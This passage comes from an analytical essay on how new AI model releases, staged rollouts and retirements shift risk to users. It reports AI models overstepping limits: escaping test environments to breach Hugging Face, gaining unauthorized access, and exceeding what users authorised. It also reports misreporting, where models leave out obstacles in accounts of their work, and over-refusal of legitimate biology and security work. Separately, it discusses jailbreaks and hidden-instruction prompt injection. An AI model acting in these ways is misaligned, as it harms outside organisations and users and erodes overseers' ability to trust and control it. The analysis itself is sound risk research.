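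But that chain also prevented some risks that arose when the three jobs were combined. The model that wrote the answer received only a transcript, so it couldn't recognise a voice or judge an accent. The model that read the answer aloud worked from text and had no sample of the user's voice, so it couldn't imitate that voice by accident.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) said that GPT-4o could transform uploaded pictures and use all its knowledge to make new ones. It contrasted this with DALL·E 3, the company's earlier image generator, and said the new capabilities brought "some new risks". Editing programs could already alter photographs, so GPT-4o may add little to what a skilled forger can do. It probably adds more for someone who has never used such a program and can now describe the change in a sentence.

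Researchers could measure that difference by giving one group the combined model and another the best separate tools, setting both the same harmless imitation task, and comparing how many people succeed and how long they take. If novices do much better with the combined model while experts do about equally well with either, the added risk comes from people who previously lacked the skill.

Watermarks could help investigators trace harm after release. OpenAI has put SynthID watermarks in supported GPT-Live audio since the end of July 2026. Suppose investigators find the watermark in 300 of 1,000 fraudulent recordings. They would know where those 300 came from, but not how many frauds the model added. If criminals would have made 200 of them with another tool, the model added 100. Researchers could estimate that number by comparing fraud rates in places that got the feature early with rates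 in places that got it later.

People who choose to speak to a model may already be lonelier than those who type, so simply comparing the two groups can't establish whether voice increases emotional reliance. OpenAI has promised to monitor reliance on GPT-Live over the long term, which can reveal a worrying trend but can't by itself show that the voice caused it. A trial that randomly assigned volunteers to speech or text for several weeks could test whether it did.

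## Whether an unchanged model carries unchanged risk

Suppose someone downloads a model to a laptop, disconnects the laptop from the internet and keeps using the model for years. This is possible with the Llama and Qwen models, among others, because their developers publish the weights. No company can then replace the model, change its filters or retire it. This is the hardest case for anyone who doubts premise (B), that people who keep the earlier model face the same risk because it has not changed.

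New releases don't change the risk of harm from an unchanged model's own answers. If the owner asks the same question every year, the chance of getting a given dangerous answer stays the same. Good advice can go out of date, for example when doctors learn that two drugs interact, but this would happen even if nobody released another model.

However, other people can use a new model to attack the laptop owner's phone or bank account. Premise (B) is about the risk people face, which includes harm unrelated to their own conversations. Most users are also less isolated than the laptop's owner. They use an old model through an app whose filters and features change, and strangers who know the model's weaknesses may be able to reach it.

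### Cyberattacks that use the new model

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

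In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web file. The attack escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. Whether such an attack harms someone depends on their browser. Their choice of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or no AI at all gives them little protection, because the attacker chooses the model used in the attack.

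These results came from a version of Astra with special access for defenders, and the ordinary version is more restricted. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up those refusals. The extra risk from its release therefore depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards.

Attackers may sometimes get past Astra's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to break the safeguards of GPT-5.6 before its launch in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in every round, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. AISI could see how the safeguards were judging its attempts, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported. But AISI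 expected further testing to find similar ones. The result is a reason for caution about Astra's safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well they work, because Astra's refusals are stronger than GPT-5.6's.

Some people try to misuse new models. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked group that tried to use Claude to generate targeting recommendations for US naval forces. Sailors on those ships could not have reduced the danger by keeping an older chatbot.

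Which model the target uses matters more when the attack passes through that model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads. Someone who lets an assistant read their email may therefore be safer with the newer model.

### Persuasion by the new model

People who use AI to persuade others choose their models too, and their targets may not know that they are talking to a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI changes people's minds. Most of the team came from AISI and the University of Oxford. They first reported their four experiments in June, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

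In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the non-political chat. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the AI models by about 13.

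Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

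In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting political harm, but fraud can succeed without a lasting effect.

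The study is good evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people in text. It is weaker evidence that a new release adds to the danger, because it was designed to compare AI with people, not new models with old ones. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so some of this ability had been available for a long time. Participants were also paid to take part, and influencing policy opinions or small donations is very different from fraud. A cloned voice might also help a fraudster, but these experiments used only text.

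### New models in defenders' hands

A new model can also protect people who never use it. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers of the affected software. The maintainers' repairs will help anyone who installs them, including the owner of an old chatbot.

Developers can improve defenders' odds against attackers by giving them access first. OpenAI said a small group of testers would initially get Astra's advanced cyber abilities, followed by more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for this approach, known as differential access. It also recommends using a model's measured capability as a stand-in for its real-world risk, which is much harder to estimate.

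In July OpenAI judged that broad access to AI for security work did more good than harm, because models at the time were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-protected systems on their own. Less than two months later it rated Astra as capable of finding and exploiting flaws in many such systems. The July judgement can't simply be carried over to Astra, because it relied on a limit in attacking ability that had largely gone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had already acknowledged that such models can both strengthen defences and enable attacks at unprecedented speed.

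The benefit also depends on people installing repairs. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can turn a published flaw into an attack more quickly, people who put off updates have less time to install them before an attack. A release could therefore make people who update quickly safer and everyone else less safe, even though both groups keep the same chatbot.

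### Known weaknesses in an old model

Attackers can keep learning about a model whose weights stay fixed. According to OpenAI's July card, the company's regular outside testers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. Criminals can presumably do the same. How much this matters for an old model depends partly on whether it shares the weaknesses found in other versions.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 150 small models. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

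The researchers sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then calculated the correlation between these rates for pairs of models, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
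| Neither | 0.779 |

Models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, and the overlap was still large between models from separate runs. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on another model trained on the same text. The ranking of attacks changed more. Across separate runs, the same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs.

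Developers often build several versions on one pretraining run. If the result holds for larger models, an attack found on the newest version has a good chance of working on the older ones. This is quite uncertain, because the models tested had only about a billion weights. They also differed by chance, whereas a company deliberately repairs known weaknesses between releases. Repairing the new version reduces the number of attacks that work on both, but leaves the old version as vulnerable as before.

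However, attacks that work on newer models don't always work on older ones. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that larger models can often understand disguised requests that smaller models can't. An older model may be safe from such an attack because it doesn't understand the request.

OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on Astra. This helps people who move to Astra, but not those who stay on GPT-5.6 unless OpenAI also updates the protections around the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate is therefore worrying, although it was measured without the model's outer filters. The test may also favour Astra if, like OpenAI's other hard tests, it draws on the older model's failures.

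### Protections that providers can update

Safeguards outside a model can greatly reduce its risk. OpenAI tested its strongest automatically discovered jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, using a benchmark of security tasks. The attacker completed 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%. Blocking caused the drop from 83% to 10%, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether the further drop to 0% involved retraining the model.

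A provider can keep improving some of these protections after it stops changing the model:

| Protection | Old model on the provider's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider can update them | Only whoever runs the copy can add them |
| Restrictions on suspicious accounts | The provider can impose them | The original developer has no accounts to restrict |
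| Classifiers that read the model's internal activity | The provider must train a separate set for each model | Only whoever runs the copy can add them |
| New safety training | Produces a new version | Whoever runs the copy must install a new version or train it themselves |
| Withdrawal | The provider can retire the model | Nobody can recall it |

Some of OpenAI's filters can serve several models. The GPT-5.6 family uses an updated version of the topic filter from GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The newest classifiers are harder to share because they detect warning signs in a model's internal activity, and those signs differ between models. OpenAI trained these classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. A company may be even less willing to train them for a model it plans to retire.

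Developers can't give an old version new safety training without changing its weights. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can apply stricter rules to users who seem dangerous. The company could block the same users from an older model, but it could not train that model to do the same without making it a new version.

A list of jailbreaks changes little for someone who runs a model on their own laptop, writes all the prompts and has no wish to use a jailbreak. The danger is greater for a shop that runs a downloaded model as a customer assistant, because strangers can type into it. If the model also reads customers' files, a stranger can hide instructions in them. The shop has to notice each new weakness and add its own protection, even though using a fixed model may have seemed the cautious choice.

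### Changes to the product around the model

When a model runs on a provider's servers, even the claim that its answers stay the same needs checking. OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.937 on self-harm in OpenAI's December 2025 card and 0.926 in the July 2026 card. A change in the test or its grading could explain this small difference.

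The product around a model can change even if the model itself doesn't. OpenAI notes that background a user has shared can carry over to a newer model, and if two models use the same stored memory, something one of them saves can influence the other. In one plausible but undocumented scenario, a new model reads a web page with a hidden instruction and saves part of it as a fact about the user. When the user goes back to the old model, that model could receive the saved text and be less able than the new one to resist it.

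Connected accounts can also make a harmless mistake harmful. If a company gives an old model access to a user's calendar and email, the model's error rate may stay the same, but an error can now delete a message instead of describing it badly. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents built on the existing model. The new product needed its own safety information even though OpenAI had released the model less than four weeks earlier.

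### Retrying blocked prompts on another model

A filter on a new model can change the risk on an older one by changing which requests the older model receives. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. They also block some harmless work, so ChatGPT and Codex let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which could be an earlier version or a smaller model from the same family.

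When a filter detects that someone has asked Claude Fable 5 for help with certain biology tasks, Anthropic automatically sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much. Users can turn the switching off, and Opus 5 may also block the request.

The number of diverted requests can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In a separate test of long tasks, evaluators found that it refused about 35% of them and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Benchmark questions are mostly legitimate, so many of these diversions were probably false alarms.

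In an invented example, an older model receives 10,000 security requests a day, 100 of them malicious. It helps with a fifth of the malicious ones, giving 20 harmful answers. A stricter filter on the new model then diverts another 1,000 requests to the older one, including 100 malicious ones. The older model still helps with a fifth of malicious requests, so it now gives 40 harmful answers to 11,000 requests, and its harm rate rises from 0.2% to 0.36%.

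People who were already using the old model get the same answers as before. Whether potential victims are worse off depends on the alternative. If the new model had no filter, it might have given the 100 malicious users better help. If it had the filter but no retry option, some of those users would have given up, and others would have opened the old model themselves. Retrying is therefore probably safer than leaving the new model unfiltered, but less safe than blocking the request completely.

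The case for retrying is strongest when the second model is much less capable, but it may not be. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, even Luna, as having High capability in cybersecurity. If the second model is also highly capable, safety depends heavily on its own filters.

### The people who stay

A release can also change an old model's measured harm rate by changing who uses it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 in December 2026, one user quoted by Blake called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. The quotation includes no reason, but refusals by other models are a likely one, since OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at launch.

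Other users have different reasons. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* describes people who use GPT-5.6 as a creative partner and one who compared losing it to losing a friend. Nobody has published the proportions, but if security researchers are more likely to stay than ordinary users, their work will make up a larger share of the old model's conversations.

In another invented example, the old and new models each produce 10 harmful answers per 100,000 in ordinary conversations and 60 per 100,000 in security conversations. After the release, 80% of ordinary conversations and 20% of security conversations move to the new model.

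| | Ordinary conversations | Security conversations | Harmful answers | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the release | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 15.0 |
| Old model, after the release | 1,800,000 | 800,000 | 660 | 25.4 |
| New model | 7,200,000 | 200,000 | 840 | 11.4 |

The old model's rate rises by more than two thirds, although neither the models nor anyone's behaviour has changed. The total number of harmful answers stays at 1,500. A provider that compared the two models after the release would find more than twice the harm rate in the old one, and might retire it in the mistaken belief that it was less safe.

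The opposite bias is also possible. If the remaining users are mostly businesses that have tested the old model on a narrow task, its harm rate will fall, and keeping it will look safer than it would be for everyone else.

Providers can reduce the problem by giving both models the same conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply, and compared the results with replies that GPT-5.5 wrote in the same way. OpenAI forecast that Sol would break its content rules about as often overall as GPT-5.5. The method could also test premise (B) if a provider ran an old model on the same sample every month. More violations on that sample would suggest that the model or its surroundings had changed, while an increase only in live traffic would suggest that the users or their requests had changed.

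OpenAI cautions that its forecasts are imperfect, partly because people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. It also excluded all conversations that used more than one modality, so the forecast provides no information about how image or voice users would affect the comparison.

### Exposure before release

A new model can cause harm before its public release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, also took part, but Astra did not.

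The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the AI agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials and five customers' datasets, among other things. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it distributed. Such a change could have affected people who later downloaded an old model, but not anyone whose copy was already offline.

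According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report traced the behaviour that led to the breach back more than two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. CBS News reports that Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing.

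Keeping an older model would not have protected the five customers from this, and neither would delaying the research model's release. Delaying a release keeps a model away from malicious users, but people outside the company can still be harmed if the company fails to contain the model during tests. After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026).

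Testing can be more dangerous than public use when safeguards are weaker. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the breach. It also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging for later tests, although a company can't anticipate every kind of target an agent might attack.

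The incident also complicates any comparison of risk before and after a release, because the period before release already includes danger from the company's own use of the model. If that danger is large, a simple before-and-after comparison will underestimate the risk the new model added, even if it correctly measures the effect of public access.

### Which links have been measured

| Possible source of risk | What the evidence measures | What is still only argued |
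|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by others | Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws in tests | How many more successful attacks its release causes, after counting those that defenders prevent |
| Persuasion by others | AI's advantage over people in text conversations | How much more harm a new model does than an old one |
| Known weaknesses | Overlap between small research models | Overlap between successive commercial models |
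| Retried prompts | How much more activity the new safeguards block | How much harm follows when users retry |
| Changes in who stays | Differences that OpenAI can remove by replaying conversations | How far such changes have raised any real model's harm rate |
| Unreleased models | The breach of Hugging Face | How often such incidents will happen |

Estimating harm from a model's capabilities is hardest for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to do this by dividing an attack into steps and estimating, with help from experts, the chance of success at each one. The method assumes that every step either succeeds or fails, though real attackers can partly succeed. The experts reviewed a finished baseline model, which may have biased their estimates towards its figures.

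Small errors in estimates of how often each step of an attack succeeds can add up. If an expert estimates that an attacker who reaches any step of a five-step attack has an 80% chance of completing it, the whole attack should succeed 33% of the time. If the true figure for each step is 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, and the expert has underestimated its success rate by almost half.

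## How staged rollouts shift exposure

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to successively larger groups of users, or one capability at a time, and can stop if something goes wrong. The practice became well known in 2019, when OpenAI, fearing misuse, published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest.

A staged rollout limits how many users encounter a fault before the developer finds it, but it doesn't make the new version safer for the people who get it.

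### Groups, capabilities and safeguards

A developer that stages a release by group chooses who gets it first, such as a random sample, subscribers to one plan, or volunteers. This protects mainly against unforeseen faults. When OpenAI introduced dots, its always-on agents, in September 2026, it started with adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, though Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait.

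In a rollout staged by capability, many people get the new version but some of its functions stay off. Users could type to GPT-4o for months before most of them could talk to it. The delay protects against hazards specific to the withheld modality and gives the developer time to write tests and filters for it.

A developer can also give different groups the same model with stricter or looser safeguards, which protects mainly against misuse. According to the system card passages in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to give only a small, separately approved group a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, went first to selected partners and trusted defenders. Researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has started releasing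 fixes.

Some rollouts are staged for reasons that have little to do with safety. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached paying ChatGPT users first, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the gradual rollout was "to maintain reliability" (Kanchwala, 2025, *ChatGPT 5.2 vs ChatGPT 5.1*). A slow rollout meant to protect the servers still limits how many people see a dangerous answer, but the staff monitoring it may be looking for crashes rather than bad advice.

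### How quickly a small stage reveals a fault

If a new version fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 conversations and users have 10 million conversations a day, a full release produces about 1,000 dangerous failures a day. A rollout stage that receives 1% of the traffic produces about 10.

If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is:

P(no failures) = (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>

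At n = 30,000 this is about 5%. A 1% stage has 100,000 conversations a day, so it reaches that number in a little over seven hours. Smaller stages harm fewer people but take longer to reveal the fault:

| Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Expected failures a day | Chance that the first day shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
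| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

A failure rate of this size is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI based the forecast on replaying old conversations, which exposes no users to the new model. It left out conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

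The calculation assumes that someone recognises each failure. If users and monitoring software catch only one failure in 20, a 1% stage has a 61% chance of producing no reports on its first day. The developer would then need about 600,000 conversations, or six days, to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and about 60 people would have had a dangerous conversation by then. A larger stage doesn't help if nobody recognises the problem. For example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its A/B test with a small group of users because they liked the flattery.

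An increase in a known failure also takes longer to notice. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 conversations and the new one fails 1.5 times in 10,000. Over three days, the 1% stage should produce 45 failures instead of 30. Even if the developer counts every failure, a standard statistical test would detect that increase only about four times in five.

When the new version is safer, a staged rollout allows more failures than a full release. If the new version halves the failure rate, releasing it to everyone reduces daily failures from 1,000 to 500. Releasing it to 1% of users reduces them only to 995, so each day at that stage allows 495 failures that a full release would have prevented. Because the developer doesn't know in advance whether the new version is safer, it has reason to start with a small stage and to keep that stage short.

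### What a small stage can miss

Some harms take weeks to develop. If a person becomes dependent on a chatbot over two months, a one-week rollout stage won't reveal it, however many people take part. OpenAI acknowledges that risk that becomes clear only over time is hard for a model to detect, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. A developer could keep following the first group after the wider release, but by then everyone else would have the model too.

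Small groups may be missing from the sample of users who get a new version first. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 involves a person with an eating disorder, and the new version fails in 1% of those. A rollout stage covering a random 1% of conversations would include about 100 of them a day, with one failure on average and a 37% chance of none. If the stage admits only adults who pay, it may include almost no teenagers with eating disorders, and running it longer wouldn't fix that.

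Attackers are unlikely to be in a carefully chosen first group of users. The developer knows who is in the group and can close their accounts, so someone planning a crime has good reason to wait for general access. A preview with little misuse is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack. Paid testers can imitate attackers, but there will be far fewer of them than people trying to get past the safeguards after the release.

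### The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 rollouts

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026. The US government had asked for a limited start after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities, and OpenAI told the government who was taking part. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Trusted partners were well suited to answering the second question. They could also notice when GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for, which OpenAI had already found in testing that it did rarely, but more often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI could learn little from thirteen days with selected organisations about how the models would treat a lonely person over several months.

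The preview's partners also could not have tested the version of Sol that reached ordinary chats in August. StartupCafe's *OpenAI înlătură limita de utilizare pentru conversațiile text cu inteligența artificială ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had adapted that version for everyday questions.

| Release | First stage | Next stage | Free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Trusted partners, 26 June | General release, 9 July; an adapted Sol for paid chat in August | Luna in ordinary chats, August |
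| GPT-6 in ordinary chats | Paying users, 7 October (Sol) | Free and Go users, from 8 October (Luna) | Included in the second stage |
| GPT-6.2 | Work, Codex and the API, 17 November | Paid chat, from 23 November (adapted Sol) | No date |

In October the stages were only a day apart, and OpenAI gave the two groups different models. A fault specific to Luna could not have appeared in the first stage, when only paying users had access and the model they had was Sol. A rollout by subscription plan can therefore be two separate releases, even if it looks like a trial on a small group followed by a wider release.

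GPT-6.2 had a similar gap. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبن إيه آي» تطلق «GPT-6.2» لتحسين فهم الصور وتنفيذ التعليمات المعقدة* describes the first stage, in Work and Codex, as a trial. People mostly use those products to write code and documents, while the chat version is for everyday conversation. The six days between the stages could still have revealed faults that the two versions share. The delay probably gave little protection against misuse, because developers could already use GPT-6.2 through the API.

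### When paying users get the safer version first

For some users, the danger of GPT-6.2's rollout is having to wait for it. In OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations, which РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* and Mynavi News link to minors, GPT-6.2 complied with safety policies in 91–94% of answers, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6.

Teenagers whose families pay for Plus can get this improvement now, but those with free accounts can't. РБК-Україна reports that Free and Go users remain on GPT-6 Luna. The risk to teenagers with free accounts hasn't risen, so premise (B) may be true of them. But the release has created a harm they can avoid only by paying or by leaving ChatGPT. Teenagers seem more likely than adults to rely on free accounts, so the people this safety work was meant for may be among the last to benefit.

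The size of the gap is uncertain. The 77–80% may describe GPT-6 Sol, which paying users had, rather than Luna. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of safety documents, includes an update to Luna dated 29 October, so Luna has also changed since it reached free users. Measuring what free users are missing would require running the current Luna and GPT-6.2 on the same conversations.

Cost is a plausible reason for the delay, since larger models are more expensive to run and Geekweek puts the total number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. However, OpenAI can make a model safer without replacing it with a more capable one, as it did in October 2025 when it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's existing default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI could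 do the same for Luna. It already estimates which users are under 18, so it could also give them the safer version first, whatever plan they have.

Families should be cautious about the reported gains, whichever plan they use. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes how Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, tested the teen mode that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the organisation's 390 prompts called for a crisis response. The teen mode gave a hotline number for 23% of those prompts, compared with 33% for the earlier ChatGPT.

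That is roughly 66 prompts against 46, a drop probably too large to be due to chance. The teen mode gave good answers to some prompts, for instance when it recognised signs of physical danger after a purge. ChatGPT's underlying models also changed in August, so the mode itself may not have caused the drop. The test predates GPT-6.2 and can't show whether the November figures are right. But it used only 390 prompts, and OpenAI could have let an outside group run a similar test before any teenager had the new mode.

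### What a rollback needs

If a stage reveals a serious fault, the developer can return users to the earlier model. This rollback is quick only if the earlier model is still running, because otherwise the developer has to load its weights, filters and other supporting software onto enough servers to handle the traffic.

Consider a hypothetical service with 1,000 servers, each running one model. During a 1% stage, 990 servers still run the old model, so a rollback means reloading 10. After a full release, the provider might keep the old model on 50 servers for people who choose it from a menu, and a rollback would mean reloading the other 950. If the provider has retired the old model, it has to reload all 1,000 and check that the old model still works with a product that has since changed.

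Keeping an old model ready uses computing capacity that could serve the new one. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6 remains in the menu alongside GPT-6.2 for now. OpenAI can therefore return people to a model that is already running, and individual subscribers can switch back on their own.

A rollback also brings back the old model's faults. If OpenAI found a dangerous error in GPT-6.2's medical advice and returned everyone to GPT-6, teenagers would lose GPT-6.2's better handling of difficult conversations. OpenAI might do better to send only medical questions to the older model, if the router could identify them reliably. A rollback also cannot retrieve an email that an agent has already sent.

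### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide that a model isn't ready for even a small public stage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorization, and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

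People who used GPT-6 Astra kept it for another seven weeks, so they avoided a model that was more likely to do things they hadn't authorised. This was more valuable because, a day after the announcement, OpenAI launched dots, which use GPT-6 Astra to act in a user's connected apps, where exceeding instructions can do more damage than in a chat window.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra didn't make GPT-6 Astra any safer. Users were still exposed to the older model's weaknesses and went without any improvements in the new one. If those improvements would have prevented more harm than the new model's overstepping caused, the decision left users worse off overall. That seems unlikely given Jain's reasons, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would settle it.

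GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its performance and cost with those of GPT-6 Astra, the right predecessor for people who never had version 6.1. OpenAI found that the two models performed about equally well on most tests of whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the card passages in thezvi's review.

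That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect and still worse than GPT-6 Astra. Because of the delay, users moving from GPT-6 Astra got a safer successor than they would otherwise have had, but it was still less safe than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect.

### Whether early users have agreed to the risk

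A staged rollout uses its first group to find out whether a product is safe for everyone else. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the risks before agreeing to take them. A subscriber who pays for better answers hasn't obviously agreed to anything similar, and a person randomly assigned to an A/B test may not know about the test.

One defense of staged rollouts is that a full release exposes everyone without their agreement and, in the example above, causes 1,000 failures a day instead of 10. This is a good argument for having a first group, but it doesn't justify any particular way of choosing one. Each person in the group faces the same risk per conversation as they would in a full release, and they face it before anyone has found the faults.

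The risk also accumulates for users who are always first to receive a release. Paying users received GPT-5.2, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 before free users. They also get the improvements early, which fairly offsets the risk if most releases are safer, but not for someone who is vulnerable to the particular fault that gets through. Choosing a random 1% of users for each release would spread the risk, since each user could expect to go first about once in 100 releases.

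Developers could ask for volunteers instead. The organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview knew they were using an unreleased model. OpenAI leaves dots off by default for Enterprise customers, so an administrator has to turn them on. By contrast, it switched on a beta feature for eligible Pro subscribers that predicts their next messages in Codex. They can turn it off, but only if they notice it.

Testing a new model on volunteers makes consent easier to obtain but harms harder to detect. People who sign up for early versions are probably more confident with technology than average, and people in a crisis are unlikely to join. A developer could use volunteers for the first stage and, once they have found the obvious faults, a small random sample for the second. For conversations about suicide or eating disorders, the developer should test as much as it can with simulated users and clinicians before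 involving people at risk.

Notifying users is easier and helps with both problems. Users who know that their model changed this morning can treat its advice with more caution and are more likely to report a strange answer. Notice is more useful if users can also switch back to the earlier model. Paying chat users can do this while GPT-6 stays in the menu, although someone whom the new model is flattering may see no reason to switch.

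Notices and settings offered to the first group don't protect other people whom the model can harm. For example, an agent in a 1% trial could send the wrong address a private file belonging to someone who never saw a notice and has no setting to change. The developer has to protect these people before the trial begins, by limiting what the agent can access and requiring the user's approval for irreversible actions.

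## User choice and the retirement of older models

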